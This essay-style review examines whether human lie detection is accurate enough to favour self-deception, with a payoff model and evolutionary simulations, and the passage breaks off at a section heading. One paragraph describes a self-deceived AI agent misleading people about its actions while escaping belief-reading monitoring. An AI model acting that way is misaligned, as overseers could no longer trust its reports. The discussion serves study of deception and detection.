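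Studies of criminal suspects avoid two of the objections to laboratory lies, because suspects choose to lie and have a lot to lose. But a suspect may have come to believe part of his own story, and researchers can't rule this out. They can in an experiment, where they assign the lie and know that the speaker knows the truth.

In most of the experiments, nobody challenges the liar's story either. Researchers have found that some ways of questioning make lies and truths differ more, so a liar who gives little away in a short monologue may give away more under questioning.

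## Whether people detect lies better outside the laboratory

Von Hippel and Trivers knew of the poor results from lie-detection experiments, but thought them a bad guide to ordinary life. In most experiments, people judge strangers whose normal manner they have never seen and are not allowed to question them, and both restrictions favour the liar. Someone who lies in a small community has to deceive relatives, friends and rivals who have known him for years and can question him for as long as they like. If such people often catch liars, they exert the selection pressure that Trivers's theory requires, even though students do badly with one-minute clips.

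Vrij rejected this defence. Von Hippel and Trivers answered him and their other critics in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), where they sorted the criticisms into ten questions, including how well people detect deception. They concluded that none required major changes to the theory. The work they cite includes a Swedish experiment on police interviewing and a survey of how students discover lies. In both, people uncovered lies mainly by comparing what the speaker said with other information.

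That matters because self-deception cannot protect a speaker against every kind of detector. A belief-reading detector is a person or tool that judges whether the speaker believes a statement, while a fact-checking detector judges whether the statement is true. When a hunter boasts of killing a deer, his neighbour might listen for a tremor in his voice (belief-reading) or check whose arrow is in the carcass (fact-checking). If the hunter sincerely believes a false boast, the tremor may disappear, but the neighbour can still see that the arrow belongs to someone else.

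### Friends and partners

Vrij (2004) found no real support for the assumption that lies are easier to detect in friends or lovers, even though people who have known a speaker for years can compare his behaviour now with his behaviour in the past. The direct comparisons Vrij cites showed no difference in accuracy. But this sort of knowledge did help with strangers in several other experiments he cites, where people detected lies better after seeing how the same strangers behaved when telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo also found a small advantage for familiar speakers.

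One explanation is that closeness also makes people more trusting. In McCornack and Parks's model, as a relationship intensifies, partners become more confident that they can detect each other's lies and more inclined to judge each other truthful. A wife may know how her husband behaves when he is nervous and still not notice it because she isn't wondering whether he is lying.

Von Hippel later helped run an experiment that met most of the conditions he and Trivers had asked for. In *Detecting deceptive behaviour after the fact* (2016), 54 groups of four to six friends held a discussion with money at stake, and the experimenters secretly told one member of each group to sabotage the decision. None of the others noticed the deception as it happened. Once the experimenters told them that someone had deceived them, however, they identified the saboteur with substantial accuracy. More confident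 participants were more often right. Interrogating one another did not improve the participants' accuracy.

This supports a delayed form of lie detection, in which people reinterpret behaviour that seemed innocent at the time. But it helps Trivers's argument only if the friends identified the saboteur from signs that she knew she was deceiving them. Believing her own bad advice might have kept her from being caught if they remembered that she had seemed uneasy, but not if they remembered that she had argued for the worst option, because a sincere friend who argued for it would have looked just as guilty. In ordinary life, nobody announces that a deception has taken place, so people must find that out some other way before they can reinterpret what they saw.

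### What questioning adds

The economists Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, provide some of the best evidence that people can detect lies face to face. They divided 310 students into buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a red or black card, which the buyer could not see, and had ten seconds to recommend a colour. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's true colour, while the seller earned €20 whenever the buyer chose red. Nobody told the sellers to lie, but those with a black card recommended red about 89% of the time.

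When sellers recommended red, buyers chose red 62% of the time if the card was red and 50% of the time if it was black. That 12-point gap is larger than the eight points in Bond and DePaulo's data, and would correspond to 56% accuracy if half the recommendations were lies. The gap may understate what buyers noticed, because a buyer in doubt could choose red to let the seller earn something too. In the quarter of cases where buyers were most confident, the gap was about 19 points.

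The game isolates the ability to read a seller's beliefs, because buyers had no facts to check and could judge only by the seller's words and manner. For each encounter that counted, an honest seller with a red card could expect €12.40 and a lying seller €10. A seller who sincerely mistook his black card for a red one might therefore have gained up to €2.40. This advantage is larger than the standard experiments suggest, though half of the buyers who heard a deliberate lie still believed it.

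Belot and van de Ven also tested the claim that questioning helps. Every buyer played ten rounds without questions and ten in which they could question the seller for 90 seconds. On average, the chance to ask questions made almost no difference, shrinking the estimated gap by 0.6 percentage points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement of about seven points or a decline of about nine. Buyers also had little to ask about a playing card. In some sessions the sellers offered holiday packages instead, with descriptions and pictures, and buyers seemed to do slightly better, but this result did not hold in every analysis.

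Another finding bears on von Hippel and Trivers's suggestion that self-deceivers gain by being more confident. Lying sellers who were confident that they had persuaded the buyer were somewhat more likely to have done so (r = .13), but among honest sellers there was practically no such relationship (r = .02). If a confident manner were persuasive in itself, it should have helped the honest sellers too. Perhaps the liars were more confident because they could tell when a lie was going well.

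A question can still help people detect lies if it puts the speaker on the spot. Belot and van de Ven describe an earlier study of a television game show whose contestants talked before secretly deciding whether to cooperate. Observers could to some extent tell true promises from false ones when the host had asked for the promise, but not when contestants volunteered it. Like criminal suspects, these contestants chose whether to lie and had a lot to lose.

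Accuracy improves much more in police interviews, provided that the interviewer has evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, compared Swedish police trainees who questioned a mock suspect however they liked with trainees who had learned to use evidence strategically. The first group judged 56.1% of suspects correctly and the second 85.4%. A companion paper, *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (2007), reports that the experiment had 82 trainees and 82 suspects. With 41 interviews in each group, the percentages correspond to 23 and 35 correct judgements. With samples this small, either percentage could be off by ten points or more, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of twelve correct judgements.

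The trained interviewers held back their evidence at first and asked questions about the matters it covered. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints on a briefcase from which a wallet has disappeared. If the interviewer tells him this immediately, he can invent an innocent reason for touching it. If she first asks what he did in the shop and whether he went near the briefcase, a guilty man may well deny going near it, while an innocent man who moved it to reach a shelf has no reason to leave that out. She then compares the answer with the fingerprints.

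The untrained group could question suspects freely, yet they were about as accurate as people who watch video clips. This counts against the idea that laboratory listeners do badly merely because they cannot ask questions. The trained group show that people can detect lies very well, as von Hippel and Trivers maintained, but the group's method might also catch a suspect who believed his own denial. A man who had come to believe that he never touched the briefcase would still deny touching it, and his fingerprints would still contradict him.

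The suspect would do better if he deceived himself only about his motives. If he remembered handling the briefcase but believed he was looking for the owner's name, he would mention it freely, as an innocent man would, and the interviewer would find no contradiction. Strategic questioning might therefore favour self-deception about intentions over self-deception about events, because intentions leave no physical evidence. This fits Trivers's view that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, although Hartwig and colleagues tested only suspects who knew what they had done.

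Vrij and others have tried to expose liars by making lying mentally harder. An interviewer might ask a suspect to tell the story in reverse order or to maintain eye contact. The extra task should overload a liar sooner than an honest person, because lying already takes more effort. Some experiments have found that these demands make lies easier to distinguish from truths.

This way of questioning gives the most support to von Hippel and Trivers's second benefit, saved mental effort. Someone who believes his false story is not holding back the truth, so telling it backwards should be easier for him than for a knowing liar. But psychologists designed these tasks because ordinary conversation is not hard enough for liars. Trivers's theory requires that listeners have long done something similar without training, and Belot and van de Ven's buyers gained no measurable benefit from 90 seconds of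 asking whatever they wanted.

### Whether people notice lies without knowing it

In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register many lies unconsciously, and that asking them for an explicit verdict hides this ability. Accusing someone of lying is risky because the accuser may be wrong, gain a reputation for attacking other people's characters, or damage a relationship she values. Ten Brinke and colleagues propose that the mind therefore keeps the information out of awareness until believing the lie would do more harm than showing distrust.

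Several experiments suggest this. In one, people watched speakers who were lying or telling the truth, and were later shown the speakers' faces too briefly to notice them. They were quicker to classify words about lying, such as "deception", after a liar's face, and words about honesty after an honest speaker's face. In other experiments, people's skin temperature dropped as they watched someone lie, which ten Brinke and colleagues interpret as a response to threat.

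In another experiment, people felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking with a friend whom the experimenters had told to lie, although they did no better than chance when asked directly whether the friend had lied. Similarly, in a bargaining game between strangers, people who had been lied to without realizing it were less interested in dealing with the same partner again.

If these reactions are common, the standard accuracy figures understate how risky lying is for the liar. A liar whom nobody accuses might still lose friends, trading partners or mates because people feel vaguely uneasy about him. Natural selection could act on those losses even if the people who avoided him never knew why. If the unease comes from signs of tension, sincerely believing the lie might remove it.

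The evidence is too weak to support much of this. Ten Brinke and colleagues agree with critics that the effects in the experiment with flashed faces are modest. A small difference in average reaction times can be reliable across a large group of people and still reveal almost nothing about whether one speaker is lying to one listener. Selection would depend on how much more often people shun liars than honest speakers when they make real decisions. Ten Brinke and colleagues predict that people will be less likely to hire liars or invest in their ventures, but they list no studies that had tested either of these predictions or most of their others.

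Ten Brinke and colleagues' account also has trouble explaining how motivation affects accuracy. In an experiment they describe, people who expected a reward for accuracy and thought the task measured intelligence were right only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for people who thought the task unimportant. They suggest that conscious deliberation interfered with the motivated group's judgments. Yet Belot and van de Ven paid buyers for correct decisions, and those buyers did slightly better than listeners in the usual experiments. Ten Brinke and colleagues could reply that being cheated out of €20 is a personal threat, whereas failing a test is not, but they would need a way to tell the two apart in advance.

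Researchers have not settled whether people detect lies better outside the laboratory. They were still arguing over unconscious lie detection in *Response* (2021), which answers a critique based on truth-default theory, Levine's theory that people assume others are honest unless they have a reason to doubt it.

### How lies come to light

Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues took a simpler approach in *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), asking college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. Under 2% had caught the lie as it was told from the liar's behaviour or speech alone. Third parties had revealed 38% of the lies, physical evidence 23% and confessions 14%. *In their own words*, an article on how people detect fraud, gives the study's figures as 32% for third parties and 18% for physical evidence, apparently with combinations of methods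 counted separately. It adds that only 14.9% of the lies were discovered as they were told.

Memory may distort such surveys, since people probably remember a dramatic discovery better than a passing suspicion. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, reduced this problem by having 25 Spanish students spend ten weeks filling in a questionnaire each time they thought they had detected a lie. The students reported 67 lies, 41 (61%) of which they had discovered without suspecting anything beforehand. About 83% of the clues that exposed these 41 lies came from something other than the liar's behaviour, most often physical evidence.

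The students detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes, which suggests that Park and colleagues' survey may overestimate how long lies usually go undetected. But students can discover a lie quickly without reading the speaker's behaviour. A student might already know, for example, that the library was closed on the evening her friend claims to have worked there. Sánchez and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of four earlier studies, in which 82% of the clues people reported came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself, though one later study did not find this pattern.

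The surveys cover only lies that people believe they have discovered, so these figures don't measure the share of lies that people detect. They do show what the successful detectors used, and experiments suggest that it works. Sánchez and colleagues report that in eight experiments, people who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while others who also knew something about the context were right 75% of the time.

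In a further experiment, from 2013, people who saw only the speakers' behaviour were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew whether each speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentives but saw no behaviour were right 97% of the time. Incentives are rarely such a clear guide in real situations, since many people with a reason to lie tell the truth. But watching the speakers made people who knew the incentives much less accurate, presumably because they let a nervous or friendly manner outweigh better information.

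Self-deception offers little protection against a listener who judges claims by the speaker's motive. People deceive themselves about things they would like to be true, so a self-deceiver usually has as much to gain from being believed as a liar does. A buyer who discounts every salesman's praise of his own goods will do so whether or not the salesman believes it.

Third parties and physical evidence are even less affected by what the speaker believes. If a neighbour saw the cousin shoot the deer, her report will contradict the boastful hunter whether he is lying or has fooled himself. Sincerity may make exposure more likely. A liar knows which facts endanger him, so he can keep the neighbour away from the conversation and get rid of the arrow. A man who believes he made the kill has no reason to take precautions, and may even ask the neighbour to confirm his story. His sincerity could affect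 how people treat him afterwards, but by then they know his claim was false.

Confession is an exception, because someone who believes his own story has nothing to confess. Self-deception could therefore prevent the discoveries that depend on the liar's admission, which were about one in seven in Park and colleagues' survey. Some of these liars were about to be found out anyway. Others may have confessed out of guilt, which a sincere speaker would not feel.

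A liar's manner could also lead people to look for evidence, even if it doesn't convince them that he is lying. If a friend blushes when you ask where he was last night, for example, you may ask someone else. A later survey asked one group of students how they had discovered a lie and another how they had come to suspect one. The liar's behaviour was the clue named by 1% of the first group and 43% of the second. When the researchers repeated the survey with more carefully matched questions, behaviour accounted for 14% of the clues to discovered lies and 38% of the clues to suspected ones.

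This is the strongest support for von Hippel and Trivers in the research on everyday lies. Even a weak cue could expose a liar if it prompted someone to investigate and find proof, and a speaker who believed his story would be less likely to prompt an investigation. The size of this risk is uncertain because the students described only lies they thought they had identified. They may have forgotten the many times they suspected an honest person, or remembered a liar as nervous only after learning the truth. In Sánchez and colleagues' study, only 39% of the detected lies had aroused any suspicion before the students discovered them, so a more convincing manner would not have prevented the discovery of the rest.

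### Whether good lie detectors could fool themselves

If people were as good at detecting lies as von Hippel and Trivers claim, their theory would face a different problem. In her commentary *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, Ellen Fridland (2011) argues that the evolutionary motive they propose conflicts with how easy and common self-deception is. People who are good at seeing through deceit should also see through their own, which would make self-deception difficult and rare.

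Deceiving another person and deceiving oneself are only loosely analogous. A listener can look for signs of dishonesty in a speaker's face, voice and hesitations, but people don't observe themselves this way when they recall their own behavior. Their motives also differ. A buyer has reason to look for flaws in a claim about a horse because she loses money if she believes a false one, while a man who would like to think he is a good driver has no such reason to question that belief. Even someone skilled at detecting lies may not use that skill on a claim she likes.

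Many self-deceivers also never tell themselves anything they could recognise as a lie. For example, a smoker who skips articles about lung disease would have to notice a pattern in what he avoids reading to catch himself, and skill at judging other people's statements would hardly help with that.

Fridland's objection is stronger when the self-deceiver already has the facts. The hunter was there when his cousin shot the deer, so he has better evidence than any listener that his story is false. If people are good at comparing claims with what they know, it is puzzling that he doesn't do so. Trivers's model of two stores requires a barrier that prevents this comparison, and the evidence that conscious and unconscious memories can diverge shows only that such a barrier is possible. A false belief about one's courage or generosity, where the evidence is scattered and open to interpretation, would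 be easier to maintain than one about who fired an arrow.

The objection could also be tested, because it implies that people who are good at detecting others' lies should deceive themselves less. The test would be hard to run on ordinary listeners, because they differ so little in ability. Training can create larger differences, but the skill it teaches may be useless for detecting self-deception. The Swedish police trainees caught far more liars once they learned to hold back their evidence, but this method works only if the suspect does not know what the interviewer knows.

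## How much detection it takes to favour sincere belief

Listeners catch some lies, and they catch many when they have evidence. The detection rate above which a liar would do better to believe his own story depends on what he stands to win, what he loses if a listener distrusts him, and how much the false belief harms him afterwards. A small model makes this trade-off explicit. Its payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but its detection rates for ordinary listeners come from Bond and DePaulo.

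### The payoffs of lying, self-deception and honesty

Suppose a hunter's cousin killed a deer that the hunter had helped to track. Back at camp, the hunter can say so, or he can lie that he killed it himself, or he can come to believe that he killed it and say that sincerely. Six quantities decide which of these pays best:

- B is what the false claim gains him if the listener believes it.
- H is what the true claim gains him if she believes it.
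- C is what he loses if she judges him a liar.
- K is what the false belief costs him later, for example because he overrates his skill and goes after a dangerous animal alone.
- q is the probability that she judges him a liar when he is lying, which is her hit rate.
- f is the probability that she judges him a liar when he is sincere. For true claims this is her false-alarm rate, and the model assumes that it is the same for false claims he believes.

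The average payoffs are then:

lying = (1 − q)B − qC

self-deception = (1 − f)B − fC − K

honesty = (1 − f)H − fC

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that self-deception beats lying when

(q − f)(B + C) > K.

Sincerity persuades the listener in a share q − f of cases. In each, the speaker gains B and avoids losing C, so the benefit is B + C.

When self-deception competes with honesty, the term fC cancels, because both speakers are sincere and listeners distrust them equally often. Honesty wins when

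K > (1 − f)(B − H).

The right-hand side is the extra reward for making the false claim instead of the true one, multiplied by the chance that the listener believes the false claim. So self-deception is the best of the three options only if K is below both limits. The first limit depends on how well listeners tell liars from sincere speakers, and the second on the size of that extra reward.

### Near-chance and accurate listeners

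Let B be 10, H be 6 and C be 5. An ordinary listener has a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. A liar facing this listener can expect 0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 5 = 2.95. The table compares the ordinary listener with two better ones. One has the accuracy that Hartwig and Bond estimated for statistical equations, with both kinds of error equally common, and the other is almost always right. The last row adds a check on the facts.

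| Listener (hit rate, false-alarm rate) | K | Lying | Self-deception | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (47%, 39%) | 2 | 2.95 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Ordinary (47%, 39%) | 1 | 2.95 | 3.15 | 1.71 |
| Statistical equations (68%, 32%) | 2 | −0.20 | 3.20 | 2.48 |
| Very accurate (95%, 5%) | 2 | −4.25 | 7.25 | 5.45 |
| Very accurate, with a fact check | 2 | −4.85 | −0.35 | 5.45 |

With an ordinary listener, self-deception is better than lying if the false belief reduces the payoff by less than 0.08 × 15 = 1.2. Self-deception is therefore best if the reduction is 1, and lying is best if it is 2. Near-chance detection weakens Trivers's theory without refuting it, because an eight-point gap can still make a false belief worthwhile if the reduction is less than about an eighth of the gain from the lie. The 12-point gap shown by Belot and van de Ven's buyers would raise the limit to 1.8.

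Better detection makes self-deception more attractive. If K is 2, lying is the best choice until the gap reaches about 13 points, and self-deception is best from then on. Honesty is never best, even against a listener who is right 95% of the time, because she trusts everyone who seems sincere and the self-deceiver tells a more favourable story than the honest person. This changes only if the false belief does more harm. Honesty would be best against that listener if K were above 3.8, and self-deception would not be worthwhile even against a perfect reader of beliefs if K were above 4, the difference between B and H.

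### Adding a fact check

The very accurate listener in the fourth row is a belief-reading detector. Suppose that someone now also checks the facts and exposes 80% of the false claims that she believed. An exposed liar loses C. An exposed self-deceiver gains nothing from his claim, but nobody punishes him, because people accept that he made an honest mistake. His average payoff becomes

0.95 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 2 = −0.35.

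An honest speaker still gets 5.45, since a check cannot expose a true claim as false. The self-deceiver loses nearly all his advantage despite the lenient treatment. Even if holding the false belief did him no harm, he would get only 1.65.

A much less thorough check is enough. With a very accurate listener and a K of 2, honesty overtakes self-deception once the check exposes 19% of false claims. If the false belief does the believer no harm, the threshold is 40%, or (B − H)/B, however well the listener reads beliefs. A boast that brings only slightly more than the truth stops being worthwhile at an even lower rate of exposure.

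*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies Trivers's theory to AI systems, describes the same difference between the two kinds of detector. A self-deceived agent may report its beliefs accurately and still mislead people about what it has done. A detector that reads beliefs would miss this, and only a check on the agent's actions would reveal it.

Nobody knows how often people check false claims in ordinary life, because the surveys cover only lies that somebody discovered. People must check claims about motives and character less often than claims about events that others saw, so self-deception should be most useful when it concerns motives. The strategic questioning of suspects also suggested this.

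### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that self-deceivers look as honest as people telling the truth. If they still reveal part of the truth, and sincerity removes only half of the eight-point gap, the most harm a false belief can do before it outweighs the benefit of seeming sincere to an ordinary listener falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The limit also falls to 0.6 if listeners act on only half of their suspicions. They may well act on fewer, because an ordinary listener who hears mostly honest people should hardly change her mind when someone seems to be lying.

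Repetition strengthens Trivers's case. The model subtracts K for each claim, but a man may acquire a false belief once and benefit from it many times. If believing in his own courage lowers his payoff by 2 over his lifetime, and he boasts of it to ordinary listeners twice, sincerity is worth 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, so self-deception beats lying. A belief about himself that came up in hundreds of conversations could benefit him even if listeners were much worse at detecting lies than they are. The harm might also recur, however, since a man who overrates his courage takes a risk each time he acts on that belief.

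A defender of Trivers might argue that C should be much larger, because a known liar can lose his friends or his life. Raising C does widen the range in which self-deception beats lying. But ordinary listeners also distrust 39% of honest speakers, so severe punishment falls on them almost as often. If C were 50, an honest speaker could expect to lose about 16 and would do better to say nothing. When people can keep quiet at no cost, self-deception can beat both lying and silence only if

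K < (1 − f/q)B,

however large or small the penalty. With ordinary listeners this limit is about 17% of B, and with the very accurate listener about 95%. Severe punishment therefore cannot make up for poor detection. *Shibboleth*, a computer model of outsiders who imitate a group's signals, points the same way: *Shibboleth* found that recognition of dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than cost did. The limit does not apply to people who have to answer, such as a man whose neighbours accuse him of theft and would take his silence for guilt.

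The model also leaves out the skilled liar. Someone who practises until he looks sincere gets the same benefit as the self-deceiver, but puts in the effort of practice instead of losing K. He can also still act on the truth. How well people detect lies determines only how much someone gains by looking sincere. Self-deception is favoured only if it also reduces the payoff less than practice does, and nothing in the model guarantees that.

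### Published models of self-deception

Byrne and Kurland (2001), in *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game*, addressed a dispute between Trivers and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who argued that the disadvantages of self-deception outweigh its benefits. They modelled the mind as a set of separate modules, so one part can mislead another.

Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, simulated animals that fight over resources. One animal owns the resource and another may challenge the owner. Each estimates its chance of winning and fights if the expected gain is positive. Each animal inherits two biases. An internal bias makes it over- or underrate its own strength, and an external bias makes it look stronger or weaker to opponents than it is. An animal whose two biases match believes the same falsehood it displays, so Ramírez and Marshall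 treat it as a self-deceiver. An animal that displays more strength than it believes it has is a conscious deceiver.

They built Trivers's premise into the payoffs. Conscious deceivers incur a penalty that grows with the difference between the two biases, whether or not they fight. All deceivers incur a further penalty for exaggerated displays. Populations of 500 animals then evolved for 5,000 generations. When conscious deception was penalised, the two biases tended to converge, so that animals deceived themselves about as much as they deceived others. This happened if the prize was large enough relative to the loss from a fight and the animals judged each other's strength inaccurately enough. When they judged strength accurately and the prize was far larger than the loss from a fight, conscious deception survived.

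The simulation shows that believing its own bluff can benefit an animal under some conditions, even though it leads the animal into fights it cannot win. This answers a reasonable objection to Trivers. But no animal in the simulation detects a lie. Ramírez and Marshall assume that conscious deception carries a penalty, whereas the debate about human listeners is over whether that penalty is large enough. In terms of the hunter's payoffs, they fix the value of looking sincere in advance and show that it can exceed K. Their penalty also fits mental effort at least as well as the risk of getting caught, since it applies even if nobody is suspicious.

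Some false beliefs evolved in the simulations for a reason unrelated to deception. In a simpler version, owners could not mislead their opponents and always faced challengers determined to fight. The owners still did best with a biased view of their own strength, because the bias compensated for errors in judging the opponent. They did best to overrate themselves when the prize was worth between one and two times the cost of a fight, and to underrate themselves when it was worth more. Overconfidence in an animal or a person is therefore weak evidence that it evolved because others could detect lies.

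### How deceivers respond to better detection

Other theorists have studied how deceivers and detectors affect each other, but without including self-deception. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses a game in which a sender knows which of two things is true and wants a receiver to guess wrong. A detector with fixed hit and false-alarm rates flags some of the sender's messages, and the receiver, who knows these rates, decides whether to believe him.

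The receiver should ignore both the message and the detector if she already thinks one answer is much more likely than the other. With a weak detector, this is the normal case. Suppose the detector has an ordinary listener's rates and both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad. According to Pawlick and colleagues' equations, the receiver should let the alarm influence her only if she already put the chance of each answer between about 46.5% and 53.5%. A detector that caught 90% of lies and raised false alarms on about 30% of truths would widen that range to 25–75%.

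This weakens the calculation that favoured self-deception at a K of 1, which assumed that a speaker is always harmed when the listener judges him a liar. If she rationally ignores most of her impressions, he usually loses nothing when she judges him a liar and gains nothing from a belief that improves her impression of him. But people may not be so rational, and someone who shuns a stranger because of a vague unease can harm him whether or not the unease is good evidence.

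Pawlick and colleagues also found that detectors whose hit and false-alarm rates add up to more than 100% encourage senders to tell the truth most of the time, while detectors below 100% encourage them to lie. An ordinary listener's rates add up to 86%. In the narrow range where she uses the alarm, a sender would tell the truth about 46% of the time, compared with 75% against the more aggressive detector. In this game, a liar loses only if the receiver guesses correctly and isn't punished for the lie itself, so the result may not carry over to a community where liars lose their reputation.

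Deceivers can even gain from better detection. Pawlick and colleagues describe a company that hides decoy computers among its real ones to trap hackers. If a tenth of the computers are decoys, a hacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything. With a better detector, he sometimes decides not to attack, which spares some of the real computers.

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, asked whether better detection helps honest cooperators. Their simulated players imitate successful neighbours on a grid and come in three types:

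- Conditional cooperators cooperate unless they recognise the other player as a cheat.
- Open cheats never cooperate, and the cooperators recognise them with some fixed probability.
- Hidden cheats never cooperate either, but pay to pass as cooperators, and nobody ever recognises them.

In part of the range that Szolnoki and Perc studied, the number of cooperators hardly changed as they got better at recognising open cheats, because hidden cheats replaced the open ones. Where the temptation to cheat was stronger, cooperators could take over the whole population at a moderate rate of detection but lose it again at a higher one. The three types form a cycle: cooperators beat open cheats, hidden cheats beat cooperators, and open cheats beat hidden ones because hiding lowers a cheat's payoff. The cycle could break if hiding lowered the payoff enough. With the weaker temptation, cooperators took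 over completely once hiding lowered a cheat's payoff by more than about 0.4 (mutual cooperation being worth 1) and cooperators recognised more than about 27% of open cheats.

A hidden cheat resembles a self-deceiver because he takes a fixed loss and escapes a particular kind of detector. But he resembles a well-practised liar just as closely, and Szolnoki and Perc do not say what he believes. Their results support the general claim that better detection can select for kinds of deception that the detector misses, but they do not favour any one way of escaping it.

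Liars could also respond by telling smaller lies. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) includes speakers who choose how large a lie to tell. A larger lie does more for the speaker's aims, but the listener is more likely to notice it, so the best size depends on how well the listener detects lies. The programmers designed the lying and detecting strategies themselves, as imagined first steps of an arms race, so the simulation does not show that evolution would produce them. But it identifies an easy alternative to self-deception, as when the hunter might say that he and his cousin both hit the deer.

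### Whether weak detection is the result of an arms race

Trivers's defenders can answer the 54% figure by arguing that an arms race has already removed the liars whom listeners could catch. According to Zareyan's 2018 thesis, *A sheep in wolf's clothing*, self-deception can evolve to hide the remaining cues only after detection has become so precise that ordinary trickery fails.

Zareyan's thesis models "deep" deception, in which a deceiver imitates several signals at once, such as another animal's colour and movements. It does not model self-deception, which is hard to define in other species. Deep deceivers were most common when victims' mistakes did them serious harm and cruder deceptions took little effort to detect. This supports part of the reply, since pressure from detectors can produce deception that is harder to see through. But an arms race may never begin. *A sheep in wolf's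 clothing* (2019), a journal article on the same subject, points out that victims can respond to deception by ignoring the signal altogether, and that a race can begin only if they evolve ways to detect the deception instead.

Even a long arms race need not leave the detectors performing near chance. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, describe a parasite that tricks other animals into raising its young. Its mimicry evolves rapidly but remains imperfect because the hosts keep evolving too.

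Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, found a more surprising way such a race could end. In their model, people meet at random and play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Each person inherits preferences about the outcomes and a level of cunning, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When a more cunning person meets a less cunning one, he has some chance of deceiving her completely, so that he learns her preferences and can make her believe whatever he likes about his plans. Otherwise the players see each other's preferences, and each plays the best response to the other.

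In almost all games, everyone in a stable population has the lowest level of cunning and cooperates. Such a population is stable only if the gain from cheating is less than the "effective cost of deception". Each higher level of cunning has a cost and a chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, and the effective cost is the smallest ratio of cost to chance. If the level with the smallest ratio costs 1 and works half the time, the effective cost is 2, so cooperation survives if cheating gains 1.5 but not if it gains 3. When the gain from cheating exceeds the effective cost, no population is stable, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population cycles endlessly between naive cooperation and a mixture of cunning and naive people.

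In Heller and Mohlin's model, one trait covers both deceiving others and seeing through them. Deceiving brings no net benefit in the stable population, so nobody has reason to develop the trait, and people are poor lie detectors as a result. This explains weak detection without assuming that liars have become too skilled to catch, and it also fits people's readiness to believe each other. But it requires that people who are not being deceived read each other perfectly. When Heller and Mohlin allowed for errors, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma was no longer stable at any cost of deception. Real people make many such errors, so the result is better evidence that weak detection can arise this way than that it did.

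Two recent models suggest that the race might never end. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) studied senders who lie or tell the truth about a coin toss, and receivers who cannot detect lies and can only trust everyone or no one. Lying spreads when more than half of the receivers are believers, and belief declines when more than half of the senders lie. In an infinitely large population, the proportions of liars and believers cycle forever. In a finite one, each side eventually settles on a single strategy, and the side with less at stake is more likely to win because it evolves more slowly and can exploit whatever strategy the faster side has settled on.

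Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, modelled a population of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who are honest and also make the effort to verify what others tell them. When deception takes moderate effort, deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because they don't spend effort on checking. The three types therefore rise and fall in turn. Song and colleagues then added agents that never change their strategy, which they describe as AI systems. On a grid where 13% of agents always told the truth, about 85% of the rest became deceivers, because they had plenty of easy victims. When 29% always investigated, about 66% of the rest told the truth.

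Song and colleagues also report that penalties for exposed deceivers change the cycle without stopping it. This result is little guide to real punishment, because a higher "penalty" in these simulations reduces what a deceiver loses when exposed. The simulations deduct 0.4 for deceiving and 0.25 for checking. With those values, a deceiver who meets an investigator loses 0.15 with no penalty and only 0.03 with the largest penalty shown. The cycle itself does not depend on how the penalty is defined, and it is another way weak detection can arise. When most people are honest, checking is wasted effort, and those who stop checking do better than those who continue.

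So an arms race could produce today's poor listeners, but so could the lasting absence of one or a lapse in vigilance. Anyone defending the arms-race reply must also explain why listeners do so badly in experiments, where most of the liars know they are lying. Listeners who had kept an old skill at catching conscious liars would catch these easily. Defenders of the reply must therefore add that listeners lost the skill, presumably because it became useless once most deceivers believed what they said.

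That would bring the conscious liars back. If listeners' hit rate falls towards their false-alarm rate, looking sincere loses its value, and a liar does better than a self-deceiver because he does not pay K. As liars spread, good detection becomes useful again. None of the published models includes both self-deceivers and listeners whose skill evolves, but the hunter's payoffs show where such a population could come to rest. Liars and self-deceivers can coexist only if they do equally well, which requires that

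q − f = K/(B + C).

If false beliefs do little harm compared with what is at stake, the gap will be small. With the payoffs used above, one would expect an eight-point gap if a false belief lowered the payoff by 1.2. This is the best case for the reply, because it makes weak detection something Trivers's theory could predict rather than a problem for it.

But the same equation holds if K is what a liar gives up to learn to control his face and voice. A population of clumsy and skilled liars, none of whom believed their own lies, would settle at an equally small gap, so measuring how well people detect lies cannot distinguish the two histories. That would take evidence about self-deceivers, particularly whether people who believe their own false claims look more honest than people who know they are lying.

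## Whether self-deceived speakers are harder to catch

A direct test of Trivers's claim would need three groups of speakers: people who make a false claim and believe it, people who make the same claim knowing it is false, and people who make it truthfully. Listeners would judge every speaker without knowing which group the speaker was in. If Trivers is right, listeners should disbelieve the liars most often and believe the other two groups about equally often. The main experiments on self-deceived speakers each leave out at least one of these groups or measure something other than whether listeners think the speaker is lying.

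### Self-deceptive people who are told to lie

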